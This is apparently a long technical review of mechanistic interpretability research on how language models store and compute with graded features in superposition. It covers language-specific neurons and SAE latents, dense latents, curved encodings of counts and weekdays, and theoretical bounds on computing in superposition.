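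The four features in the table's first row form two opposite pairs, which need no bias even for graded values. A middle layer could therefore hold graded features in opposite pairs without leaving this trace, which is a reason for caution about the other layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that features that are less binary or less exclusive than word sequences may use mechanisms that barely affect these statistics. So although the measurement can detect the kind of superposition that suits word sequences, it can't show that contexts avoid superposition.

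### Neurons for French, Go and patents

To find neurons that respond to particular contexts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over sequences of up to 512 tokens. The sequences came from parliamentary proceedings in nine languages, source code in nine programming languages, and nine sources of training data, such as patents. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French text from one for French nouns, so the researchers also recorded the activation on every token. They found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that responded almost exclusively in one context. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one neuron responded to the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

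They then tested how much the models rely on these neurons by ablating them (fixing their activations at 0). In the smallest model, ablating one French neuron increased the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other contexts. In the largest model, ablating a single neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has 43 times as many neurons and may spread its representation of French over more of them. A model with a neuron that responds only to French may therefore also represent French elsewhere.

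A feature with its own neuron may still share its direction. Each layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons, which write to a residual stream with 512 dimensions, so some of their output directions must overlap. A neuron that responds only to French could still write along a direction that overlaps those of other features.

Gurnee and colleagues also caution that nobody can yet show conclusively that a neuron responds to only one feature. For a French neuron, for example, researchers would have to define exactly what counts as French and then check the neuron's activations on billions of tokens. The neuron's feature may also differ slightly from the one they named. Many code neurons, for instance, are inactive in code comments. Rare features are especially easy to miss. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than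 half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which seldom appeared among the random tokens used as negative examples.

### Crisp, rare and exclusive at the same time

Even if context neurons are as specialised as they look, the comparison does not isolate the effect of gradedness. "Social security" and "this text is French" differ in at least four ways:

| | "Social security" | "This text is French" |
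|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two words settle it | Many weak cues |
| Frequency | One token per occurrence | Every token of a French text |
| Overlap in time | Never on the same token as another word pair | On the same tokens as many word sequences and topics |
| Importance | Helps with a few predictions | Helps with predictions throughout the text |

The toy models described earlier suggest that each of the last three differences matters. Frequent features interfere with others more often, features that occur together tend to get perpendicular directions, and the most important features tend to keep their own dimensions. A model might therefore have a neuron dedicated to French even if the French feature were perfectly binary.

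Two of Gurnee and colleagues' arguments are also in tension. They argue that graded features are harmed more by alternating interference, but also that whether toy models use superposition depends mainly on the harm from simultaneous interference. If the second argument is right, contexts are hard to store because they occur together with so many other features, and gradedness matters less.

Some contexts do exclude each other. Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Since a text is rarely both, a later layer can use information about the context to determine which feature is active. Features specific to different contexts could therefore share neurons efficiently, and the features that represent the contexts might share neurons in the same way.

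Not every subtle property has its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that signals false statements, but probes with few neurons performed poorly. Accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect the probe detected the model's response to an unexpected ending rather than falsehood. In either case, the signal presumably varies by degree and is spread over many neurons.

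### How a model uses its German neuron

Quirke and colleagues' study of the German neuron suggests why a context might be so important. They ablated the neuron by fixing it at its average activation on English text, which increased the fully trained model's loss on German text by more than 10%. Part of the effect was direct, because the neuron raises the probability of common German tokens. The rest came through later neurons that respond to the start of common German sequences and predict the next token, but only when the German neuron is active. Ablation more than doubled the loss on a selected set of three-token sequences that depend on this mechanism.

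Quirke and colleagues speculate that this arrangement reduces interference. Unrelated text might partly activate the neurons for German sequences, and requiring the German neuron to also be active would block many of these false detections. If they are right, a reliable context feature makes it easier to store word sequences in superposition. Protecting it from interference would then help the model, no matter how graded the feature's value is.

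The same study shows that a neuron's accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses it. During training, 229 neurons separated German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point. Most soon lost this ability, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. The tests also compared only German with English, so a neuron that responded to Dutch as well would have passed.

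### Language features in larger models

Studies of larger models often analyze the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of individual neurons. An SAE is a model trained to reconstruct activations from a large learned set of units, called latents, with only a few active at a time. Each latent has one direction for computing its value from the activations and another for adding its contribution to the reconstruction.

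Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much more active they were in one language than in nine others. They studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In most languages, one latent stood out. When they removed the directions of a language's two highest-ranked latents from the activations, the loss rose much more for that language than for others.

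The separation was incomplete. In six layers of the smaller Gemma model, the second-ranked latent for French was also one of the top two for Spanish, and ablating the French latents noticeably affected Spanish in some layers. French thus has a direction that mostly affects French and may share another with a related language.

Deng and colleagues also found that language latents respond to context by degrees. A French noun on its own hardly activated the Spanish latent. At the end of a Spanish sentence, the same noun activated it more strongly, though less than a Spanish noun did. The increase was smaller for a Korean noun. A running total of Spanish evidence would produce this pattern, but the study used only five sentences per language and reported averages, which might hide a mixture of high and low values.

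In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) used a stricter filter on Llama 3.1 8B. They kept only latents that were active in each of 100 sentences in a language, then discarded those also active in each of 100 strings of random tokens. Fewer than five latents usually remained per language. In Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, one latent was much more active than the rest and almost inactive in the other languages. Ablating the top two latents increased the loss substantially only for the target language.

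English was the exception, with fewer latents than the other languages. Its strongest latent was barely active, and ablation hardly changed the loss. English is the model's main language, so frequency alone is evidently not enough to give a feature a clear direction of its own. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts. Alternatively, the model may treat English as the default and mainly represent departures from it.

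Chinese and Portuguese each had one dominant latent. Chinese is the only one of the five languages that uses Chinese characters, so a single character is strong evidence for it, whereas identifying Portuguese often depends on weaker cues. If gradedness were the main reason for having a separate language feature, the model might not have had one for Chinese. This comparison is only suggestive, because the presence of a latent does not show how much capacity the model gives the feature.

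The number of latents a language appears to have depends partly on the filter used to select them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identifies the language of a text by counting occurrences of active language-specific latents, with results comparable to those of fastText, a standard classifier. Each latent tends to respond to a particular aspect of a language, so together they serve as a set of cues. Wong and colleagues' main filter would exclude such a latent for being inactive in just one of the 100 sentences, although the number of latents they found was stable for thresholds of 80% and above.

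Even if ablating a direction affects mainly one feature, other features may still overlap with it. If two features have directions of length 1 with a dot product of μ, removing the first direction reduces the second feature's signal along its own direction by only a fraction μ². In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016, so the reduction is about 0.02%. Even an overlap of 0.3 reduces the signal by only 9%. The direction for French could therefore overlap slightly with those of thousands of other features, and ablating it would still affect mainly French.

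### Signals that are almost always on

Most features of a language model are rare, but some SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens. These dense latents evidently reflect signals in the model itself, although researchers had suspected that they were by-products of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B, counting a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents had no comparable effect.

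Many dense latents come in nearly opposite pairs, including most of those active on more than 30% of tokens. An SAE latent's activation can't be negative, so two latents with opposite directions can together represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense latents clearly carry graded information. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. One pair correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token, and ablating that pair changed the uncertainty.

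This is the best evidence discussed here that dense signals are concentrated in an identifiable subspace. It does not establish that sparse features stay out of that subspace, though one measurement comes close. Sun and colleagues examined the subspace spanned by ten directions of the residual stream that have little direct effect on the next token. Only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of the length of their reading direction in this subspace, and three quarters of those latents were dense. But a random direction in the model's 2,304 dimensions would have only about 7% of its length there, so most sparse latents would fall below that threshold by chance.

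Another group of dense latents may use the same direction for different concepts in different contexts. One pair of opposite latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues used the pairs to steer the model's output, then had another language model judge which concept each continuation matched. For the most successful pairs, 2% to 5% of the judgements were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The direction may act as a register whose meaning depends on the text, although it could also represent one general property that is hard to describe.

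Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. SAEs also sample rare features unevenly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the number of latents needed to find a concept was systematically related to the concept's frequency. When an SAE has a latent for French but none for an obscure phrase, the cause may be the SAE's size rather than how the model stores the two features.

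Two other studies suggest that larger models don't generally reserve dimensions for their most frequent or important features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) compares toy models that represent only the most frequent features, without interference, with toy models that represent many more features in overlapping directions. It places large language models in the second group, partly because their loss varies with model size as it does in those toy models. The study compares the amount of superposition and does not distinguish binary from graded features.

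*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models align the directions of related important features instead of keeping them nearly perpendicular. Its evidence comes from a small set of semantic features with human ratings. An earlier paper, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), notes that changing one feature to steer a model often has unintended effects on others, as one would expect if their directions overlap. Because people rate these features by degree, they may be an example of graded features that share directions because they are related, which would be the same helpful interference seen earlier with months and band members.

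### Varying only gradedness

None of these experiments changes how graded a feature is while keeping its frequency, importance and co-occurrence fixed. Researchers could do this by training small language models on artificial documents with planted contexts. Each context would apply to the same share of documents, last for the same number of tokens, and occur equally often with every other feature. Some contexts would each have a single marker token, while others would have only weak cues.

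Matching importance is harder, because a marker that is always right would make its context more useful than weak cues could, so the marker has to be wrong sometimes. Suppose a context applies to half the documents, and the model has to predict whether it applies. The 25 cues in the earlier French example would then provide about 0.49 bits of information, the same as a marker that is right 89% of the time. Both allow the same reduction in loss, but the marker produces only two possible log-odds, about 2.1 and −2.1, while the cues produce 26.

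The researchers would then measure the capacity of each context's feature, the feature's overlap with others, and the error when a later layer reads it. If gradedness makes sharing harder, the model should give contexts with weak cues more capacity than those with markers, or drop them more often. If capacity instead changes mainly when the researchers vary frequency or co-occurrence, those factors would explain the difference between word sequences and contexts.

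The researchers would have to measure the stored values as well as control the input, because the model might turn the sum of weak cues into a nearly binary value before storing it. Gradedness also changes a feature's kurtosis, which determines whether sharing reduces the loss in Scherlis and colleagues' model. The experiment should therefore cover a range of frequencies, with kurtosis values above and below the threshold at which sharing begins to reduce the loss.

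Researchers could run a rougher version on existing models by comparing languages that are about equally common in the training data but differ in how much they resemble another language. Gurnee and colleagues' nine languages include Greek, which has its own alphabet, and Portuguese, which shares most of its letters and many of its words with Spanish. If gradedness matters, Portuguese should have a more clearly separated direction than Greek. However, its similarity to Spanish could have the opposite effect by leading the model to use a shared direction for both languages.

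## Graded quantities stored along curves

The graded features described so far each have one direction, and a feature's value is stored as a length along it. A network can instead store the value as a position on a curve that spans several dimensions. This uses more dimensions but can protect the value from interference.

### Length and position

Suppose a feature can take any value from 0 to 1. In a length code, it contributes a fixed direction multiplied by the value. In a position code, the contribution always has length 1, and its direction depends on the value. On a half circle, for example, the value z becomes the vector

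(cos 180z°, sin 180z°)

so 0 points right, 0.5 points up and 1 points left.

With a length code, every weighted sum of the activations rises or falls steadily with z. A single ReLU neuron can therefore detect high or low values, but not middle ones. On the half circle, the second coordinate, h2, is largest in the middle, so a neuron that computes ReLU(h2 − 0.9) is active only when z is between 0.36 and 0.64. The vectors for z = 0 and z = 0.5 are perpendicular, so separate readouts can select them as if they were different features.

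Interference also distorts a value less when the value is stored along a curve. If interference adds 0.1 along the direction of a length code, the reading changes by 10% of its range. On the half circle, which is 3.14 long, the same amount of interference along the curve changes the reading by only about 3% of its range. Interference towards or away from the centre changes the length of the vector but not the value.

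The length can then carry other information. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write a feature's contribution to the activation vector as

ρ v(z)

where ρ is how strongly the feature is present and v(z) is a vector of length 1 that depends on its value. In a length code, a reading of 0.4 might come from a value of 0.4 or from weak evidence for a value of 0.8. Here the two cases give vectors that point in different directions.

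Extra dimensions also let a later layer compute more functions of the value. Modell and colleagues point out that a short arc in two dimensions is enough if the layer only needs to read the value itself. If the curve bends through p + 2 dimensions in a suitable way, a weighted sum can compute any polynomial of degree p.

### What a finer curve costs

A compass heading θ is a convenient example because it has no endpoints. A network could store it in five dimensions as

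(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

This vector has length 1 for every heading. Two headings that differ by φ have a dot product of (1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ)/5, which is 1 when the headings are equal and 0 when they are 72 degrees apart. Five evenly spaced headings therefore have perpendicular vectors. Beyond 72 degrees, the dot product falls to −0.25 and then rises to 0.2 for opposite headings.

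Adding cos 3θ, sin 3θ and so on makes the curve longer and the peak narrower, at a cost of two dimensions each time:

| Dimensions | Difference at which vectors become perpendicular | Length of the curve | Error from a push of 0.1 along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 8.9 | 4.1° |
| 11 | 33° | 19.9 | 1.8° |
| 21 | 17° | 38.0 | 0.9° |

In the earlier example with 20 other active features in a 768-dimensional layer, a length code from 0 to 1 could distinguish only two levels with a margin of 3.1 standard deviations. The five-dimensional curve can distinguish eight, spaced 45 degrees apart. A length code would need a layer with about 38,000 dimensions to do the same.

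However, the curve interferes more with other features. Its vector has length 1 whenever a heading is present, whereas a length-coded value is often small. If the values are evenly spread, the interference in a typical reading of another feature has about ten times the variance it would have with a length code.

### Counting characters before a line break

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

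A linear probe recovered the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. This fit does not establish a length code, because a weighted sum also recovers values spread evenly along the half circle above with an R² of 0.986. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

A line would have made neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. If each count must be a distance δ from the next, the vector for 150 has a length of 150δ on a line that starts at zero. On a circle, every vector can have a length of 24δ. A curve that ripples through six dimensions reduces this to about 11δ. Long vectors are a problem because transformers repeatedly rescale activations to a standard size, which would make large counts on a line almost indistinguishable.

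The stored count is still imprecise, and probes trained to identify it had a typical error of 5 characters. The vectors for different counts also show the rebound seen in the compass example. As the counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors falls, becomes negative and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues describe this rebound as a form of interference and show that it happens when many vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions.

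Two interventions show that the model uses these dimensions. Setting the activations in the count subspace to zero greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for the actual count with the average for another count. Changing only these six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

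Any arrangement of 150 distinct points might pass these interventions, so they do not show that the shape of the curve matters. An attention head that compares the count with the line width provides stronger evidence. Line widths are stored along their own curve, and before the head acts, the vectors for counts and widths have cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. The head's weights rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. If the count and width were instead stored as vector lengths, the head could only multiply them, and the product would not peak where the two nearly match.

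The count subspace is active on most tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues consider it less likely to share dimensions with other features. This agrees with the earlier argument about dense features, but they did not measure the overlap.

### Days, months and ages

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months as circles. They tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 and 10, so having a circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

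In the two more capable models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the token for the starting day or month. They moved an activation to the position of a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral 7B, they also tried positions at various angles and distances from the circle's centre, and the results suggested that the angle encodes the day.

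In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B similar questions about days, months, letters and ages, and fitted a curve through the average activation for each answer. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. The most likely answer passed through the intermediate values in order along the curve, but often jumped between non-adjacent values along the straight line. By one measure, the straight paths produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's usual outputs.

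The age results bear most directly on the choice between length and position, because age is a quantity. Distances along the age curve correlated at 0.999 with distances along a matching curve fitted to the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances between the same activations. If the model stored age as a length in one direction, the average activations would lie on a line and the two kinds of distance would be the same. But the experiment used layer 28 of 32, where the activations may mostly represent the answer the model is about to give.

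Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a continuous quantity, a car's position, in a small network trained to predict video frames. Moving the activation along a curve made the car in the predicted frames climb smoothly, but moving it in a straight line made the car blur and then jump to its destination.

### A ring or seven spokes

A smooth curve can pass through seven points even if the positions between them mean nothing. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the positions between weekdays are meaningful, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, a much earlier layer than Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Later activations and outputs changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The same movement at layer 28 had a smoother effect, which suggests that Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth result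 depended on steering close to the output.

Positions between two days might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When a prompt required the model to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours.

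These positions did not represent uncertainty between two days either. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the direction of one of the days and moved towards the centre as the day became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, the activation's distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain.

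The weekdays thus behave more like seven directions than a continuous ring. The direction identifies the day and the length reflects certainty, as in Modell and colleagues' formula, but z has only seven possible values. This resembles the earlier polygons, in which a plane held several mutually exclusive features, except that certainty varies by degree.

This result is more likely with weekdays because there are only seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous quantities such as colour. They also acknowledge that the tokens for weekday names account for part of the step-like pattern. In addition, a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without calculating with it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues as evidence for this, and the months formed a circle in Prieto and colleagues' model, which only rebuilt lists of words.

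### Quantities stored along one direction

The same study provides some evidence for a direction that represents a magnitude. Clock times varied mainly along a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays. Gupta and colleagues took the difference between the activations for late and early times, removed the part that lay in the weekday plane, and steered along what remained. The predicted hour rose by 1.1 when they steered towards "late" and fell by 1.8 towards "early". Steering by the same amount in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03. The direction therefore affects the predicted hour, but because the two shifts were unequal, they do not establish that the change is proportional to the amount of steering.

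Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments come closer to testing proportionality, since equal steering steps had roughly equal effects on the log-odds within a limited range. Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies that found one-dimensional representations of longitude, latitude, birth year and death year. A successful linear probe doesn't by itself show that a representation is one-dimensional, since linear probes also succeeded on the character count, which is stored along a curve.

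To distinguish a line from a curve, researchers could apply the same push at different starting values. In a length code, the push should change the stored value by the same amount everywhere. On the half circle, a push of 0.1 to the left changes the value by 0.03 in the middle, but at either end it changes only the vector's length and not the value. If the model's output is a nonlinear function of the stored value, they would have to account for that too.

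### One feature or many narrow ones

In the counting study, a relative of the sparse autoencoder found ten features that each responded to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. For most counts, two features were active at once, and their relative strengths indicated where the count fell between them. The ten could be separate, narrow features or pieces of one feature whose value is the count.

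Engels and colleagues treat some such groups as a single multi-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measured how close 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents came to meeting them. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility.

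This makes the distinction between one feature and many a matter of degree. One of their measures is the largest share of a feature's values that can be brought close to zero by projecting them onto one direction and shifting the result. A higher share suggests that the feature is made of separate parts. The share is about 22% for values spread evenly around a circle, and 90% for ten equally common values that each have their own perpendicular direction. As a curve bends through more dimensions, each readout is near zero for more of the curve's values, so the curve looks more like a set of separate features.

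Modell and colleagues also favour a single feature, defined as a set of values with a distance between them. They assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between their representations depends only on the distance between the values. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2(1 − c)) apart, and for a small distance d between values, 1 − c is roughly proportional to d². Each small step along the curve is therefore a fixed multiple of the corresponding step in value. Adding up these steps shows that the length of any stretch of the curve is proportional to the distance in value it covers.

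Equal differences in a quantity may not correspond to equal distances along its curve. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but the spacing is uneven. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are about six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after finding that ordinary calendar distances fit poorly, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

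On the opposing view, every feature has its own direction, so the ten count features would be separate. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts that many researchers would defend this view without qualification, but he thinks it is implicit in proposals to list all of a model's features and check whether each one is safe. He compares making such a list to what a man does in a Jorge Luis Borges story, where he gives every number its own name and so misses the point of a number system.

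Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as views of the same object. The ten features reproduce the curve well, and dictionaries of different sizes produced similar ranges, so the division is not arbitrary. But describing the attention head's operation with separate features requires an interaction for each relevant pair of count and width features, whereas the curve description requires only a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complication a "complexity tax".

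The case for a single feature is stronger for character counts than for weekdays. Counts in ordinary text fall all along the curve, and the attention head acts on all of them in the same way, whereas the space between Monday and Tuesday appears to be unused. A better test would be to train a small model on text that never uses line widths between, say, 60 and 80 characters. The model should still predict line breaks at the missing widths if it represents count and width each as a single quantity, but it should fail there if it has learned a separate rule for each pair of narrow features.

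## Computing with graded values across layers

A network has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and errors in reading the stored features carry over into the new ones. If later layers compute from those, the errors can grow with depth. A layer can remove small errors from a binary feature by rounding it back to 0 or 1, but rounding a graded feature also removes the information in its magnitude.

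### Many ANDs from few neurons

The logical AND of two binary features is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x + y − 1), but doing this for every pair among 10,000 features would take about 50 million neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how a layer can do it with far fewer:

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. Its output is 0 unless at least two features in its subset are present.
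2. With enough neurons, every pair of features appears together in several subsets.
3. To read the AND of a pair, a linear readout averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and each reads any given feature with a probability of 5%. Two features A and B then share about 25 neurons. If A, B and one other feature are present, the average over these neurons is about 1.05. If A and two others are present but B is absent, the average is about 0.10, because a few of the neurons also read one of the others. If three other features are present but neither A nor B is, the average is less than 0.01.

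The construction depends on sparse inputs. When A and 19 other features are present but B is absent, the reading rises to 0.95, almost the value it should have when A and B are both present. A wider layer can use smaller subsets, which reduces this interference.

Computing AND with ReLU(x + y − 1) also depends on the inputs being binary. With graded inputs, the output is 0 unless x + y exceeds 1, so two features at 0.5 produce no output. If x and y are probabilities, the neuron returns the lowest possible probability that both properties hold. For two independent properties with a probability of 0.5 each, it returns 0, although the probability that both hold is 0.25.

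A yes-or-no feature can also be hard to compute with if the network's evidence for it is graded. Hänni and colleagues require every readout to be within a small error ε of 0 or 1 on every input. They prove that it is not enough for some cutoff to separate the two cases, because the gap at the cutoff can be so small that no further layer makes the AND of two such features readable, even by another cutoff. A value for French that builds up from weak cues may leave a gap this small.

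If the input features overlap, the layer needs a width of roughly the square root of their number, ignoring logarithms. Hänni and colleagues chain many such layers by alternating them with error-correction layers, which take a list of binary values with some interference and return the same list with less interference. A network of width m can then run circuits with about m^1.5 features per layer, to almost any depth. They name non-binary features as a gap in the theory.

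### Limits on computation

A layer can store exponentially many sparse features, but it can compute far fewer. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. They count the bits needed to specify a task. If a network can be set up to compute any list of ANDs, its weights must encode the list. With 10,000 features to choose a pair from, each AND takes about 26 bits to specify. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, which hold 8 million bits at 8 bits each, so it can encode at most about 313,000 ANDs.

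The bound assumes a fixed number of bits per weight and a constant number of layers. It covers tasks such as pairwise ANDs and permutations, and it holds even if the network sometimes makes mistakes. The earlier construction, which computes 50 million ANDs with 10,000 neurons, does not violate the bound because it computes every pair, which takes little information to specify. The readout weights select the pairs and are not counted.

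The limit also applies to graded versions of these tasks, because a network that handles every value from 0 to 1 must handle 0 and 1. Adler and Shavit's design nearly reaches the limit, but it works only for binary inputs, with few present at a time. Its outputs are exact, so its layers can be chained without accumulating error. The design must also treat inputs differently depending on how many outputs each one affects, and for some functions this number determines whether computing in superposition is possible at all. A context such as French would affect many outputs, because many later features depend on it.

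Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculate how wide a layer must be for later units to read ANDs from it. They give d binary features random directions, with k present at a time, and read every pair by adding the readings of its two features. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, and a cutoff between 1 and 2 gives the AND. The required width depends on the cutoff and on what counts as success. In the table, the formulas apply when log k is small compared with log d. The numbers in brackets come from the fuller formulas for 10,000 features with 20 present, and are only approximate at this size:

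| Requirement | Cutoff at 1.5 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches 0 | 16 k ln d (3,900) | 4 k ln d (2,800) |
| Probability of no errors approaches 1 | 8 k ln d (3,600) | 2 k ln d (2,700) |

Far more pairs have only one feature present than have both, so a higher cutoff prevents more errors than it causes. The second requirement is easier to meet because errors occur together on the same inputs. If an absent feature has a high reading, it can produce false ANDs with many of the features that are present. A few such inputs can keep the expected number of errors high even when almost every input has none.

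Graded values reduce the gap these results depend on. If active values range from 0.75 to 1, two present features add up to at least 1.5 and one alone is at most 1, so the gap is half as large as before. The layer would then need up to about three times the width, allowing for the slightly weaker interference. If active values go as low as 0.5, the gap disappears and no fixed cutoff on the sum can compute the AND reliably.

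### Rounding between layers

Suppose each layer recomputes a value and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without rounding, the errors accumulate in proportion to the square root of the number of layers. The last three columns of the table show how often the final value is wrong, with the three-level column starting from the middle level:

| Layers | Typical error without rounding | Binary, rounded once at the end | Binary, rounded at every layer | Levels 0, 0.5 and 1, rounded at every layer |
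|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 6% | under 0.001% | 11% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 16% | under 0.001% | 25% |

A binary value passes through 25 layers with almost no error if every layer rounds it. A graded value spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, and by the ninth layer the accumulated noise is larger than that. Rounding to a few levels is a compromise, but the levels have to be several standard deviations of the noise apart. With eleven levels, rounding gives the wrong level about 62% of the time in the first layer alone.

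The residual stream of a transformer carries a value forward without recomputing it, so a late layer can read a graded value written by an early one. The layers in between may add interference, but errors in the value compound only if the network repeatedly computes new values from old ones.

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extend the theory from ANDs to arbitrary computations, including graded ones. They embed many small networks, or circuits, in a large network with fewer neurons than the circuits have in total. Only a few circuits may be active at a time, and each must tolerate some noise. Their calculation of how errors grow over several layers was wrong, and a follow-up post, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changes the construction to fix the problem.

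In the corrected version, the main error takes two layers to appear. Active circuits leak noise into inactive circuits that share neurons with them, and the inactive circuits then pass it back to the active ones. Without suppression, this noise would grow at each layer by a factor of about the square root of the ratio of the circuits' combined width to the network's width. With ten times as many circuit neurons as network neurons, an error of 0.001 would reach 1 after six layers.

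The construction avoids this by using the flat part of the ReLU to set small values in inactive circuits to zero. This keeps noise from accumulating in those circuits, but noise in active circuits still grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. The number of circuits that fit grows approximately with the square of the network's width, in line with Adler and Shavit's bound.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests a modified version of this design with 557 hand-coded circuits in a network 1,000 neurons wide. Each circuit needs four neurons per layer, so separate circuits would need 2,228 neurons per layer. A circuit repeatedly rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle if a binary indicator is on, and otherwise outputs zero. The indicator is necessary because rotation doesn't shrink small errors, so without it an inactive circuit could not clear its noise.

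The circuits clean the indicator x at every layer by computing

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

This function returns 0 for any x below 0.25 and 1 for any x above 0.75, which removes small errors. Nothing similar corrects errors in the vector while its circuit is active. On average, the estimate of the vector was better than guessing the mean for the first three of five rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. With two circuits active, the estimate was better than guessing the mean in every circuit only for the first rotation.

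Noise also affected binary indicators. Once it was large enough to pass the cutoff, it turned on inactive circuits, which produced more noise. The theory's predictions held while T(d/D)² stayed below about 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d is the width of each circuit and D is the width of the network. In a network of this size, that allows only 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing any neurons. Larger networks should leave more room, but the experiment was too small to show it. One of the post's authors reports early signs that a layer of GPT-2 Small rarely has more independent circuit parts than neurons, which is well below the theoretical limit.

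### Trained networks with graded inputs

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to output the absolute values of graded inputs that could be positive or negative. An exact solution takes two neurons per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). As in their storage models, sparser inputs led to more sharing, with the same neurons computing approximate absolute values for several features. Training can therefore produce shared computation on graded values. But the inputs did not overlap and the network had only one hidden layer, so errors could not build up as they do in deeper circuits.

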